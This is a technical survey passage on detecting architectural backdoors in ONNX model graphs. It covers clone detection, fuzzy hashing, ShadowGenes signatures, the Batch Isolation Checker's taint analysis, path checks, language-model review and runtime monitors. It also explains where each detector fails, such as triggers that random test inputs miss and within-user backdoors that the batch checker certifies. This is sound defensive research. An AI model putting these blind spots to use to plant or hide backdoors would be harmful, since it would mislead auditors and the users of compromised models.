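A clone pair is two separate groups of connected blocks whose labels and links correspond one to one. Finding the largest pair exactly is too slow for big diagrams, so ConQAT starts from two blocks with the same label and works outwards, pairing their neighbours and then the neighbours of those. Where several pairings are possible, it follows the one with the highest total similarity and never returns to try the others. The similarity of blocks *u* and *v* is

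σ(*u*, *v*) = s₀(*u*, *v*) + s₁(*u*, *v*)/2 + s₂(*u*, *v*)/4 + …

where s₀ is 1 if the labels are the same and 0 if they differ, and each later term measures how well the surroundings match one step further out. Distant blocks therefore count for less. The Weisfeiler-Lehman labels described in the previous section also reflect a node's surroundings, but two such labels either match or don't, whereas this score allows partial agreement.

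Deissenboeck and colleagues tried the method on the power-train software of MAN, a German truck maker. The diagrams had 20,454 blocks, of which 4,762 remained after flattening and removing tiny fragments. ConQAT took 50 seconds to find 139 groups of clones, which covered 37% of the remaining blocks. Two of the diagrams were almost identical, and developers had unknowingly rebuilt functions already in the company's library.

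More than half of the clones were of no interest to a developer. Many consisted of blocks that only combine or split signals. The team had already given these blocks a weight of zero and discarded clones with a low total weight. Without that filter, there would have been about five times as many clones. ONNX graphs contain many nodes that only rearrange data, such as Reshape and Transpose, so a pattern search there would probably produce similar noise. But filtering by size would be risky in an audit because inserted logic can be small.

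Alalfi, Cordy and colleagues (2012), in *Models are Code too*, instead compared the text of whole subsystems. Simulink saves its diagrams as text, so they adapted a source-code clone detector into a tool called SIMONE and tested it on 357 subsystems from Simulink's own automotive examples. On the raw text, SIMONE found 116 pairs of exact clones, but only ten were of interest because the others matched on layout information. Removing more than 200 kinds of irrelevant attribute raised the number of pairs to 204, and sorting the blocks and lines into a standard order raised it to 303. When the team also replaced names and values with placeholders and let the texts differ by up to 30%, SIMONE found 1,938 pairs, covering 75% of the subsystems. The comparison method stayed the same, so most of the improvement came from normalisation and the looser threshold.

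SIMONE and ConQAT each found clones that the other missed. In one case, two subsystems differed mainly by a single adder, and SIMONE rated them 72% similar. ConQAT reported nothing because the adder split the matching part into two halves, each below ConQAT's minimum size. ConQAT can find matches that cross subsystem boundaries, which SIMONE misses because it compares only complete subsystems. An ONNX file may have no such boundaries in its main graph, and inserted logic could cross any that exist.

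### Searching for known bad patterns

A programmer looks for anything that occurs more than once, but inserted logic may occur only once in a file, so the auditor needs a library of suspicious patterns to compare the file with. Deissenboeck and colleagues suggested such a library for discouraged constructions in Simulink, and Stephan and Cordy (2015), in *Identification of Simulink Model Antipattern Instances using Model Clone Detection*, built one.

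They drew each bad pattern as a small Simulink diagram and used SIMONE to search for near copies, usually allowing a 25% difference. One pattern could require many diagrams. For a subsystem that does little except pass work to others, they drew 28 diagrams, one for each combination of zero to three blocks and zero to six subsystems.

The search covered 5,089 systems from four public collections. It reported 29 instances of that pattern and about 350 subsystems that only wrapped one or two trivial blocks. Stephan and Cordy estimated the second figure by dividing the raw count by 2.5, because the library's simplest diagrams overlapped. The search found no violations of three design guidelines that they had taken from the car industry. They thought it more likely that the collections had no violations than that the tool had missed them, but they could not tell. Planting a few known violations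 would have helped to settle the question.

In earlier tests of clone detection, SIMONE's precision and recall (the share of true clones that a tool finds) were mostly above 90%, so it can find copies of a given diagram. Stephan and Cordy did not measure whether the 28 diagrams capture the fault they were meant to describe. The same doubt applies whenever a scanner for model graphs reports nothing, because its patterns may not capture the logic they were meant to describe.

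Clone detection has also had some use in security. Alalfi, Antony and Cordy (2016) applied it to diagrams of software behaviour to find interactions that might indicate access violations.

### Fuzzy hashes and malware families

Malware authors reuse code, so analysts often want to know whether a new file resembles one they have studied. Fuzzy hashes, unlike cryptographic ones, give similar values to similar files. According to *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026), the malware databases VirusTotal and VirusShare use the fuzzy hashes ssdeep, sdhash and TLSH.

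*SIREN* (2025) explains that ssdeep cuts a file into chunks at places determined by the content, hashes each chunk and joins the results into a short string. To compare two files, ssdeep counts the edits needed to turn one string into the other and converts the count into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means that the files are effectively identical. TLSH slides a five-byte window along the file, as *Combining AI and AM* (2022) describes. It scores an exact match as 0 and gives higher scores to greater differences. With either tool, the analyst has to choose a threshold for calling two files similar.

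Even for ordinary malware, the value of these hashes is disputed. Pagani, Dell'Amico and Balzarotti call ssdeep the de facto standard for sharing information about known malware in *Beyond precision and recall* (2018), but they found no conclusive study of which fuzzy hashes suit program files. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) considers ssdeep unlikely to be useful for malware analysis because reordering a file's contents disrupts the hash. It adds that fuzzy hashes have helped find code that different malicious programs share.

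Fuzzy hashes such as ssdeep are much less useful for auditing a model file, because most of the file is weights. The 1,680 ONNX files examined in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* take up about one terabyte, or roughly 600 megabytes each. An ssdeep string has at most 64 characters for the main comparison, so each character covers around ten megabytes of such a file. A few dozen inserted nodes take up only kilobytes, so they would change one or two characters at most, and the altered file would score close to 100 against the original. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can change almost every weight and bring the score down to 0, even though the graph is the same.

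If the weights are in a separate file, the auditor can hash the main file alone, which consists mostly of the graph. That removes the problem of scale, but the hash still depends on node names, metadata and node order. In SIMONE's first run, 106 of 116 matches came from layout information, which shows how much such details can distort a comparison of raw text.

Analysts also use hashes that reflect a program's structure, such as the import hash, which summarizes the sequence of outside libraries that a Windows program calls. *Family Ties*, by Vitale, van Liebergen and colleagues, examined how 11 features, including fuzzy and structural hashes, affect how malware is grouped into families. *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025) compared import hashes with the three fuzzy hashes and warned that none of these methods works well against deliberate evasion.

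YARA is a widely used scanning tool that checks files against rules written by analysts instead of comparing whole files. A rule lists strings of text or bytes and sets a condition, such as at least two of them occurring. ONNX stores operator names as readable text, so a YARA rule can detect that a file contains an If operator. YARA is poorly suited to checking what the operator is connected to, because the connections depend on value names that differ from file to file. A useful rule for inserted logic has to describe connections, so it needs a tool that reads the graph.

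Clustering tools compare malware samples by the structure of their call graphs. They measure the distance between graphs, often with an approximate edit distance, and group nearby samples, so an analyst who has studied one member of a group has a good idea of what the others do. This works because the malware's author usually wrote most of its code. In an altered model file, almost everything comes from the legitimate model, so a clustering tool would probably group an altered image classifier with clean ones of the same architecture. The auditor therefore needs to match small parts of the graph rather than compare whole graphs.

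### How ShadowGenes searches a graph

HiddenLayer's scanner came out of the company's work on backdoors. Schulz and Evans report that their team downloaded more than 50,000 models from Hugging Face to keep false alarms low while it wrote signatures for malicious graphs. After looking at many graphs, the researchers noticed that they could recognise a model's family from its repeated subgraphs, so they adapted the signatures to identify families automatically.

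ShadowGenes first converts the file into a simple graph that does not depend on the file's format. The graph records each node's name, operator and links to other nodes. It omits the values of constants, so a signature cannot distinguish multiplication by a harmless scaling factor from multiplication by a trigger pattern.

The scanner then groups nodes into linear blocks, which are runs of nodes without a split or a merge, so that it has fewer objects to search. A new block starts wherever a node reads from two or more others or feeds two or more others. Constants do not count as inputs here, because so many operators use them that counting them would break up nearly every run.

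The clean version of the five-node classifier is a single linear block. In the extended copy from the previous section, an extra node reads both the photograph and Gemm's scores. ShadowGenes would divide that graph into three blocks: the photograph, the five original nodes, and the extra node with the final scores. This makes the split and merge easy to see, but they are not suspicious in themselves, because ResNet, a common family of image classifiers, splits into two branches and merges them throughout most of its graph.

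A signature lists the linear blocks that must be present and the links between them. The one for DeBERTa, a family of language models, has five blocks:

1. ConstantOfShape
2. Mul, then Equal
3. Where
4. Expand
5. GatherElements, then either Add or Transpose

Wildcards let a signature match variations of a pattern. A question mark stands for exactly one operator of any kind, and an asterisk stands for any number of operators, including none. Small ResNet models have two convolutions in a part of the pattern where larger ones have three, so an asterisk lets one signature cover both. The signature also sets how many times a block may repeat in sequence, how many parallel copies of a link must exist, and how many times the whole pattern must occur before the scanner reports it.

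To match a signature, ShadowGenes first checks that every listed block occurs somewhere in the graph. It then finds each occurrence of the first block and follows its links to see whether they lead to the remaining blocks. It counts the complete matches and reports the model once there are enough. Some families share so many parts that no single pattern identifies them, and for these Schulz and Evans combine several patterns. Their signature for the VisionTransformer family requires four patterns, each of which also occurs in other models.

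This is Type 3 clone detection, with wildcards in place of a similarity threshold. It misses Type 4 clones unless someone writes another signature for them. For example, LayerNormalization, a common step in language models, became a single operator in version 17 of the ONNX operator set. Older files use several simpler operators instead, so signatures written for newer files missed them. Correcting for this raised the true-positive rate by fifty percent in several families.

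The asterisk accepts any operators, including inserted ones, and nodes outside the pattern do not affect the match. A file that matches the ResNet signature therefore contains the ResNet pattern, but it may also contain other logic.

### What the model zoo test measured

Schulz and Evans tested ShadowGenes on the ONNX model zoo, a public collection with 1,483 verified models in 104 families. They had written signatures for 101 of those families. The scanner assigned 1,430 models (96.42%) to the right family and seven to a wrong one. The mean true-positive rate was 97.49%, the precision was 99.51% and the false-positive rate was 0.47%.

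These figures measure how well ShadowGenes recognises model families. A true positive is a ResNet labelled as a ResNet, and a false positive is another model labelled as a ResNet. The test included no altered graphs. The 0.47% is the seven wrong labels divided by all 1,483 models, so it does not estimate how often a backdoor scanner would flag a clean file.

The mean true-positive rate also gives small families as much weight as large ones. More than forty families have three models or fewer, and the scanner identified every model in those. It did worse on some larger families, identifying 135 of 166 EfficientNet models and 8 of 15 MNASNet models.

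Schulz and Evans do not appear to have set any models aside for testing. They describe adjusting signatures after early runs on ResNet missed too many models, and using file names to correct family labels after seeing false positives. Both are reasonable ways to develop a tool, but the final scores then partly reflect how well the signatures fit models the researchers had already seen. They say they plan to test on a broader dataset.

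ModernBERT, a successor to the language model BERT, provided a small independent test when it appeared while the team was writing up its work. None of the existing signatures matched it. The researchers had not expected a match, and they wrote two new signatures within an hour. A signature library can therefore grow quickly, but only after someone obtains an example, and the available examples of malicious graphs come from researchers.

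Recognising the family can still help an auditor. If a file described as an image classifier matches no known image family, the description needs checking. A scan can also show that a model combines parts from different families. ShadowGenes found both ResNet and Sequencer2D patterns in a model that reads text from images, which made sense because the first part processes the image and the second handles the character sequence. Once the auditor knows the family, they may find a public model with the same architecture for a rough comparison, although it would not be a trusted copy of the file.

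Schulz and Evans write that they have also applied the technique to branches that suggest malicious manipulation of the output. They publish neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate for this use, even though the team could have measured false alarms on the 50,000 models it had downloaded. Palo Alto Networks and JFrog also have warnings for architectural backdoors in ONNX files.

A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no test of clone detection, fuzzy hashing or graph similarity on tampered model graphs. Childress and colleagues list a related idea as a promising research direction but give no results for it. When software designs a network automatically by trying many architectures, a lightweight fingerprint of each graph could reveal a sudden change in structure before expensive training finishes. Until someone tests these methods on tampered graphs, an auditor whose scan finds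 no matches can conclude only that the stored patterns are absent, and cannot estimate the probability that the file is clean.

### A learned detector that leaves out the operators

*OCGEC* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a graph neural network trained to detect backdoored models, but the graph it examines is not the one stored in the model file. For an image classifier, each node is a convolution filter, described by its weights, and links join every filter in one layer to every filter in the next. The formal description omits operators such as Relu. The five-node classifier would become sixteen unconnected nodes with 27 weights each, and the extended copy would produce the same graph unless the added logic contained convolution filters.

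OCGEC can be trained without examples of backdoors. Jiang and colleagues trained 2,048 small clean models for each task and converted them into graphs. They then trained a neural network to condense each graph into the coordinates of a point and to enclose the clean models' points in as small a sphere as possible. The detector flags any model whose point falls outside the sphere. Its AUC ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 across image, speech and text tasks. All the backdoors came from poisoned training data, so the detector was not tested on inserted operators.

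Even for poisoned models, the detector may have learned partly to distinguish poorly trained models from well-trained ones. The clean models learned from 2% of the available data and the backdoored ones from 50%. On German traffic signs, the clean models were about 45% accurate and the backdoored ones about 97%. The same doubt applies to a further experiment with larger networks, where the clean models learned from 10% of the data and the backdoored ones from 50%.

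## Finding out what a flagged part of the graph can do

In the extended copy of the five-node classifier, the diff left one node unexplained. That node, Block, takes the photograph and Gemm's two scores as inputs and produces the final scores. Block could be a correction for dark photographs or a backdoor, and neither a diff nor a pattern search can show which.

Researchers have published several methods for investigating a flagged part of a graph. Information-flow analysis traces which inputs can influence which outputs, and it can prove that a particular kind of influence is absent. Checks on paths and operators can narrow down where a backdoor might be, but they can't prove what a path is for. A language model can give an opinion on the path's purpose. Running the model under audit can prove that a backdoor exists if someone finds the trigger, but harmless runs can't rule one out.

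### Keeping the users in a batch apart

The most rigorous of these methods is the Batch Isolation Checker, which Nicolas Küchler and three colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich describe in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*. A server that runs a model for many people usually processes several requests in one batch, then splits the output and sends each person their own part. This uses the hardware more efficiently, but it puts different people's data into the same arrays. The team built the checker after showing that an architectural backdoor could let one user read or change the answers meant for others in the batch.

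The checker tries to prove non-interference, which means that each user's output depends only on that user's own input. Suppose someone submits the same photograph twice, first in a batch with a picture of a cat and then in a batch with a medical scan. If the model satisfies non-interference and has no random operators, the photograph gets the same scores both times.

The underlying technique, taint analysis, comes from software security. An analyst marks data at its source and tracks where it goes, for example to find out whether an app sends a user's contacts over the network. In ordinary compiled programs, taint analysis can usually find only potential leaks because their control flow is so intricate. A model graph has much simpler control flow, which Küchler and colleagues argue makes a proof possible.

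The checker first labels each user in the batch with a number. For every array in the graph, it then creates a shadow tensor, an array of the same shape that records whose data might have influenced each element. It labels the input arrays according to how the server fills the batch, and gives weights and other constants a neutral label because they come from no user.

Next, the checker goes through the graph and works out the labels of each node's output from the labels of its inputs. If each user's part of the model's output has only that user's label, the checker certifies the graph as safe for batching. If any part has another user's label, it reports a possible leak.

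### The minimum-maximum shortcut

Taint analysis usually needs only a few labels, such as "sensitive" and "not sensitive". Here each user needs their own label, and any combination of users could influence any of the millions of numbers in a large model's arrays. A batch of 64 users has 2⁶⁴ possible combinations.

The checker doesn't need to know the exact combination. It only has to distinguish numbers that depend on no user, on one user, and on more than one. The smallest and largest labels are enough for that. Each number in the graph therefore gets three entries: a set of flags *F*, the smallest label *a* and the largest label *b*. When an operator combines two numbers, the result gets

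(*F*, *a*, *b*) ⋆ (*G*, *c*, *d*) = (*F* ∪ *G*, min(*a*, *c*), max(*b*, *d*)).

The number depends on one user if the smallest and largest labels are equal, and on at least two if they differ. The neutral label is (∅, +∞, −∞), where ∅ means no flags. Combining it with user 1's label, (∅, 1, 1), gives (∅, 1, 1) again, because min(+∞, 1) and max(−∞, 1) are both 1. Multiplying a user's data by a weight, which has the neutral label, therefore leaves the data's label unchanged.

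The shortcut discards some information. A number that depends on users 1 and 3 gets the same label as one that depends on users 1, 2 and 3. This doesn't affect the proof, because both numbers mix users. Later combinations can never raise the minimum or lower the maximum, so once a number depends on two users, it can't later look as if it depends on one.

The flag marks random values. Like a weight, a random number doesn't depend on the user, but nobody knows its value in advance. This matters for operators such as Gather, which copies selected rows from an array. If the row number is a constant in the file, the checker can determine which row Gather will copy and pass on that row's labels. If it is random, the checker has to allow for Gather copying any row.

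### Two photographs in one batch

Every operator needs a rule for its labels, and Küchler and colleagues note that most rules are much simpler than the operators. Relu changes each number separately, so its rule copies the labels. The rule for addition combines the labels of the two numbers being added. Conv, matrix multiplication and ReduceMax (which finds the largest number in an array) calculate each result from a group of numbers, so their rules combine the labels of the whole group. Reshape and Flatten only rearrange data, so their rules rearrange the labels in the same way. Gather and Scatter (which writes values to selected positions) need custom rules. The analysis also covers implicit flows, in which one user's data determines what happens to another's without being copied.

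Suppose two users each send one photograph to the five-node classifier. Conv calculates each of its results from 27 numbers in one photograph, 27 weights and an added constant. All of user 1's numbers have the label (1, 1), written here without its empty set of flags. The weights and added constant are neutral, so the result also has the label (1, 1). Relu copies the labels, GlobalAveragePool averages within one photograph, and Flatten only rearranges the numbers. Gemm calculates each user's two scores from that user's row of sixteen numbers. User 1's scores have the label (1, 1) and user 2's have (2, 2). These are the required labels, so the checker has proved non-interference for a batch of two.

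Now suppose someone has added a scaling step between Flatten and Gemm. The step divides all 32 numbers in the batch by the largest of them.

| Step | User 1's labels | User 2's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs enter | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Conv to Flatten | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Find the largest of the 32 numbers | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Divide by it | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Gemm | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

The largest number comes from only one of the photographs, but the checker can't determine which, and user 1 might learn something about user 2's photograph either way. Both users' scores now have the label (1, 2), so the checker reports a possible leak. The labels don't show why somebody added the scaling step, and the reason may be innocent.

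### Results on 1,680 files

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on models from the ONNX Community, a collection on Hugging Face that had 546 repositories in May 2025. They used the 519 with permissive licences. Many repositories contain the same model at several levels of precision. The team kept only the int8 and fp16 versions, which store numbers in eight and sixteen bits, and this left 1,680 files.

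The checker proved 361 of them (21.5%) free of leaks between users and found leaks in 269 (16%). The other 1,050 files, nearly two-thirds of the total, received no verdict. A file needed to meet several conditions before the checker could analyse it:

- It had to pass ONNX's own validity check.
- The size of every array had to be fixed once the team had chosen values for the variable dimensions, such as the length of a text.
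- The model had to process batches, and the team had to know which dimension of each input and output separated the users.
- The checker had to have a rule for every operator in the graph.

The third condition is hard to meet when checking hundreds of unfamiliar models. The team assigned default settings based on the names of the inputs and checked special cases by hand. A missing verdict is therefore not evidence of suspicious logic. Küchler and colleagues expect fewer problems when a company checks a model it is about to deploy, because its engineers should know the settings.

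The analysis was fast enough to be practical. Even the most complex models took less than half an hour on a rented server with 32 virtual processors, and a company would have to analyse each version only once.

Küchler and colleagues did not measure a detection rate for backdoors. They argue that the checker detects their own attacks by construction, because the attacks move data from one user's position in the batch to another's and the labels track every such move. The argument is sound for graphs the checker can process, but it doesn't apply to a graph that receives no verdict.

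### A leak that nobody inserted

All the leaks came from DynamicQuantizeLinear, a standard ONNX operator. Quantisation makes a model smaller and faster by storing numbers with less precision. This operator finds the smallest and largest numbers in an array, divides the range between them into 255 equal steps, and rounds each number to the nearest step. The array contains data from every user in the batch, so they all share the same range.

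Suppose user 1's numbers run from 0 to 2. If that user is alone in the batch, each step is about 0.0078, and 0.5 rounds to 64 steps, or 0.502. If user 2's photograph extends the range to 10, each step is about 0.039, and 0.5 rounds to 13 steps, or 0.510. User 2's photograph has slightly changed user 1's result. In terms of labels, this is the same problem as the scaling step in the table.

Küchler and colleagues thought this leak might be difficult to exploit. *Quantamination* (2026) has since shown that an attacker can use dynamic quantisation to steal sensitive data from other users in the same batch. It attributes the danger to improper implementation or configuration, and notes that mainstream machine-learning frameworks often recommend dynamic quantisation as a first step in speeding up a model. The checker had therefore found a real privacy flaw in 269 public files, but it had found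 no attacks.

Like quantisation, mixture-of-experts models can cause such leaks without anyone intending it. Küchler and colleagues cite earlier work on these models, which send different pieces of text to different specialised parts of the network. In some of them, which part processes one user's text depends on the other texts in the batch.

### What the checker leaves open

A proof applies only to the input sizes the checker analysed. If an operator behaves differently on long texts, a proof for short ones doesn't cover that behaviour, and Küchler and colleagues warn that a backdoor could activate only at particular sizes. They say a company must check every variant it deploys. The checker can't analyse models in which the size of an array depends on the data, and it needs new rules as ONNX adds operators.

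The proof also assumes that, outside the graph, the server assembles and splits batches correctly, the compiler translates the graph faithfully, and a user's position in the batch doesn't depend on anyone's data. If the model keeps information between requests, as chatbots do during a conversation, the server must also keep each user's information separate. Küchler and colleagues exclude timing attacks, in which an attacker learns something from how long a request takes. They suggest extending this kind of proof to compilation and deployment.

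Some reports of leaks will be wrong because the rules are cautious. If a graph subtracted user 2's number from itself and added the resulting zero to user 1's score, the rules would label the score (1, 2), even though no information about user 2 could reach user 1. A certificate of safety is still a proof, within the assumptions, but somebody needs to examine a reported leak to find out whether it is real.

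The most important limit for an auditor is that the checker tests only for non-interference. Suppose the block in the extended copy of the classifier is a backdoor that turns "cat" into "dog" when a trigger is in the photograph. For user 1, the block reads user 1's photograph and scores, which all have the label (1, 1), as do the final scores. The checker would correctly certify the graph as safe for batching, but the backdoor would still work.

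Any influence of one user's photograph on another user's scores breaks the rule. But a user's scores are supposed to depend on that user's own photograph, so an auditor can't use a label that records this dependence to distinguish a backdoor that uses it from ordinary classification. Adding more labels of this kind would not solve the problem. To find such a backdoor, the auditor has to consider how the photograph influences the scores.

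### Tracing paths around the trained layers

Langford and colleagues recommend following the data from the raw input to the first trained layer and checking that nothing has modified the route or branched off from it. They recommend the same check for the output and for any layers whose weights never change.

In the extended copy of the classifier, this check finds the path that runs from the photograph through Block to the final scores and bypasses all 482 learned numbers.

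Bypasses also have legitimate uses. For example, many language models take a second input, a mask that marks which positions in a text are only padding, and pass it directly to every layer. An auditor can use the path check to find a route and see what it connects, but still has to read the operators along the route to decide what it is for.

Langford and colleagues advise auditors to inspect the compiled graph, after all optimisations. They consider compiled graphs among the easiest representations for spotting separate and interleaved paths, but warn that optimisation also makes the graph harder to read. They say a harmless part of the graph of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, looks a lot like a backdoor.

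Netron displays the operators of an ONNX graph. Torchviz, another common viewer, draws only the components that have learned parameters, so its diagrams would not show most architectural backdoors.

### Limiting chains of untrained operators

A detector without trained weights usually needs several operators in a row. Langford and colleagues therefore suggest banning consecutive activation functions (simple operators such as Relu that transform each number) or, more generally, any sequence of several operators without trained weights. They would exempt known harmless chains with an allowlist. They consider it infeasible to list every malicious combination instead.

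Their example for the allowlist is Mish, an activation function that computes *x* × tanh(ln(1 + *e*ˣ)). A file may store this as three nodes, Softplus, Tanh and Mul, none of which has weights. An auditor who knows the pattern can approve it after checking that all three nodes are there, in the right order and with the right connections.

A strict version of the rule would need a long allowlist. Even the clean five-node classifier contains a chain of three unlearned operators (Relu, GlobalAveragePool and Flatten). Language models contain another in every layer, where the attention mechanism multiplies two arrays, scales the result and converts it into proportions. The rule's usefulness depends on how many such patterns ordinary models contain and how exactly the allowlist describes them. Langford and colleagues report no detection rate or false-positive rate for either the rule or the path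 check.

They also recommend banning hypernetworks, networks that produce the weights of other networks. A hypernetwork can reprogram the whole model while it runs, so an auditor can't tell from the graph which weights the model will use.

Langford and colleagues' last suggestion, a weight sandbox, is meant to disable a backdoor without finding it. The user adds a small trainable layer before the model's input and another after its output. The first layer changes the photograph slightly, so the trigger no longer reaches the detector in the form the attacker expected. They tested this on their own backdoors and found that it partially disabled them with a minor loss of accuracy. But the backdoor remains in the model, and a different input could still activate it. The user also needs data and time to train the new layers.

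### Review by language models

A person can read a suspicious block and judge what it is for, but a large model has thousands of nodes. On 21 January 2024, Langford and colleagues tested whether language models could do the reading, using two chatbots that were free at the time, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. They supplied the source code of six architectures with backdoors and two without, and asked three questions. They first asked whether anything looked suspicious, and then whether the chatbot could identify a backdoor. For the third question, they defined an architectural backdoor, gave an example, and asked whether the code contained anything similar.

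When asked whether anything looked suspicious, Bard identified three of the six backdoors, and its answers about the other three would have helped an expert find them. But it also named five harmless components in one clean architecture and four in the other. ChatGPT identified none of the backdoors, although two of its answers would have helped an expert, and it named between five and ten harmless components in every architecture. When given the definition and the example, Bard identified only two backdoors and ChatGPT again identified none.

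Langford and colleagues concluded that Bard generally did better than the people in their user study. The trial was much too small to give reliable error rates, and both chatbots are long obsolete. It also used source code, which has readable names and a familiar layout, rather than the exported graphs an auditor of ONNX files would have.

*Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025) proposes giving the graph to a language model. The paper is concerned with TensorFlow operators that can access files or the network, which isn't always obvious from their names. For example, an operator that developers use for printing can append text to a file, and one meant for debugging can send data to another computer. A scanner that looks only for names like "ReadFile" will miss them.

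The method begins with conventional scanners. If those find nothing, a program extracts the graph and its metadata and puts them into a prompt that guides the language model through three steps. The language model first assesses whether each operator could read a file, write a file, send data or receive data. It then looks for suspicious sequences, such as an operator that lists the files in a folder, followed by one that reads a file and one that sends data to another computer. Finally, it classifies the graph as malicious or not and explains why. An auditor can check the explanation by looking up the named operators in the graph.

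Nabeel and Starov report no test set or error rates for the method, so there is no evidence of how many malicious graphs it would find or how many clean ones it would flag. The method is also limited to looking for file and network access, and a backdoor that only changes a classifier's answer needs neither. The same approach might work for such backdoors, but it would need a prompt about something quite different.

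Küchler and colleagues describe detection by language model as heuristic or probabilistic, in contrast to their own deterministic checker. Their checker can prove one property but can't show what a block is for. An auditor can get a possible explanation for any block from a language model, but has to verify it before relying on it.

### Searching for the trigger

An auditor can also run the model and try to activate the backdoor. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, takes each answer the model can give and searches for the smallest patch that produces it when added to almost any picture. If one answer needs a much smaller patch than the rest, that patch may be a trigger.

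Childress and colleagues warn that Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a single visible trigger, may miss architectural backdoors whose triggers depend on conditions in several branches or on a combination of patterns. Triggers that work only when complete are also hard to find, because the search improves a patch gradually, guided by changes in the model's scores, and a partial trigger doesn't activate the backdoor's detector.

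Childress and colleagues point out that activation clustering and similar methods look for unusual activity caused by poisoned data, and that a dormant architectural backdoor may cause none. These methods are therefore no substitute for examining the flagged part of the graph.

A trigger found by searching is stronger evidence than anything in the graph alone, because anyone can run the file and watch the classifier's answer change. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that no trigger exists, because the classifier's input has 150,528 numbers and no test could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible photographs.

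### Sandboxes and runtime monitors

A sandbox is an isolated environment that stops a program from affecting the rest of the computer. Nabeel and Starov strongly recommend one for any model from an untrusted source, even after a scan. It limits what a malicious model can do to files and networks, but it must pass on the model's outputs, so a backdoor that makes a classifier label a cat as a dog works just as well inside a sandbox.

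Two systems from 2026 monitor a model while it runs. Both record system calls, a program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to another computer.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that models need only a narrow and predictable set of interactions with the computer. Their system, MOAT, has a list of the actions to expect while a model loads, trains or makes predictions, and treats anything else as suspicious. They tested it on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstrations of known attacks, and 334 models from an earlier dataset. It detected every type of attack in the tests, with a false-positive rate close to zero. They count attempts to compromise the computer as attacks, but expressly exclude attacks on the model's predictions.

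ModelShield, presented in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026), looks for harmful behaviour by comparing system calls with 195 patterns, such as reading a private key and then sending a similar amount of data to another computer. It separates the model's calls from those of the surrounding software, and it supports 17 frameworks, including ONNX Runtime.

On a dataset published with a defence for pickle files, ModelShield flagged 47 of the 84 malicious files and none of the 252 clean ones. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran but did nothing harmful, and most of those only printed a message. Nine needed software or an operating system that the test machine lacked, four were broken, and one contained no malicious code after all. Ali and Case also scanned 145,000 recent uploads to three model hubs and found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. One of them gave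 an attacker remote control of the victim's computer, and users had downloaded it 108 times in three days.

These results concern harm to the computer. Under either monitor, the extended classifier would differ from the clean one only by a little more arithmetic, which requires no suspicious system calls, so there would be no reason for either monitor to flag it. The same applies to any backdoor built from standard ONNX operators. TensorFlow is a partial exception because it has file and network operators, and ModelShield detected all four published attacks in its test that abused such operators. *DITTO* (2026), a scanner for pickle files, also focuses on harm to the computer. The 92 malicious models in its benchmark run commands, open network connections, manipulate files or steal data.

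A monitor can report harmful system calls only if they happen during the test. ModelShield generates its own inputs, such as a random image for a vision model or a sequence of tokens for a language model. Ali and Case acknowledge that malicious code may activate only on specific inputs, and a random image is very unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger.

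## Telling legitimate optimisation from inserted logic

A model graph rarely reaches its users in the form its developers wrote. An exporter translates it, an optimiser makes it faster, and a quantiser often makes it smaller. These tools add and delete nodes, introduce constants and sometimes change the model's outputs. Auditors check for the same changes when looking for tampering, so they will flag many harmless files.

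### What ordinary tools do to a graph

The ONNX Optimizer is the default tool for simplifying ONNX graphs. *OODTE* (Louloudakis and Rajan, 2025) describes its 47 passes, each of which makes one kind of change. Fusion passes merge nodes, elimination passes remove redundant ones, and rewrite passes adjust the graph for compatibility. By default, the tool runs only fusion and elimination passes. Nobody seems to have measured how often such changes set off a backdoor scanner, but we can tell from how each detector works which changes are likely to interfere with it.

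Constant folding does arithmetic in advance. Suppose a graph has one node that divides 1 by 255 and another that multiplies the photograph by the result. The first node always gives the same answer, so an optimiser can delete it and store 0.0039 as a constant. A graph diff will then show a missing node and a new constant. Some folded constants are large arrays, such as the grid of positions that an object detector uses, and an auditor listing the constants could mistake one for a stored trigger pattern. An auditor with a reference file can repeat the calculation and check that it gives the same array.

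Operator fusion merges neighbouring nodes, as in the merged copy of the five-node classifier, and it can also change weights. Many image classifiers follow each Conv with BatchNormalization, a node that rescales Conv's results using stored numbers. With a mean of 2, a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2), a scale of 3 and an offset of 1, it turns a result *y* into 3(*y* − 2)/2 + 1, which is 1.5*y* − 2. Suppose, for simplicity, that Conv has a single weight of 0.6 and an added constant of 0.4. Changing these to 0.9 and −1.4 makes the second node unnecessary, because

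1.5(0.6*x* + 0.4) − 2 = 0.9*x* − 1.4.

The fused Conv computes the same function as the original pair, apart from rounding. However, the weight hashes will not match for any layer the optimiser has fused this way, and a graph diff will show one node deleted and another changed.

Layout changes alter the order in which an array stores its numbers. The classifier takes all the red values of a photograph first, then all the green and all the blue, while other software keeps the three colours of each pixel together. A converter adds Transpose nodes to switch between the two layouts, and it may also reorder the weights. A diff lists the new nodes as additions. Langford and colleagues recommend following the raw input to the first trained layer, but this check will also stop at a Transpose placed between the photograph and Conv.

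Quantisation usually adds the most nodes. A common scheme replaces a number *x* with the integer *q* = round(*x*/*s*) + *z* and later recovers roughly *s*(*q* − *z*), where the scale *s* and the zero point *z* are constants. In an ONNX graph, this can require a QuantizeLinear node and a DequantizeLinear node wherever the precision changes. A quantised copy of the classifier could easily have more of these than original nodes. A diff, a comparison of weights, an inventory of constants and any rule against long chains of untrained operators can all flag them. Dynamic quantisation also causes the leak between users that the Batch Isolation Checker found in 269 public files.

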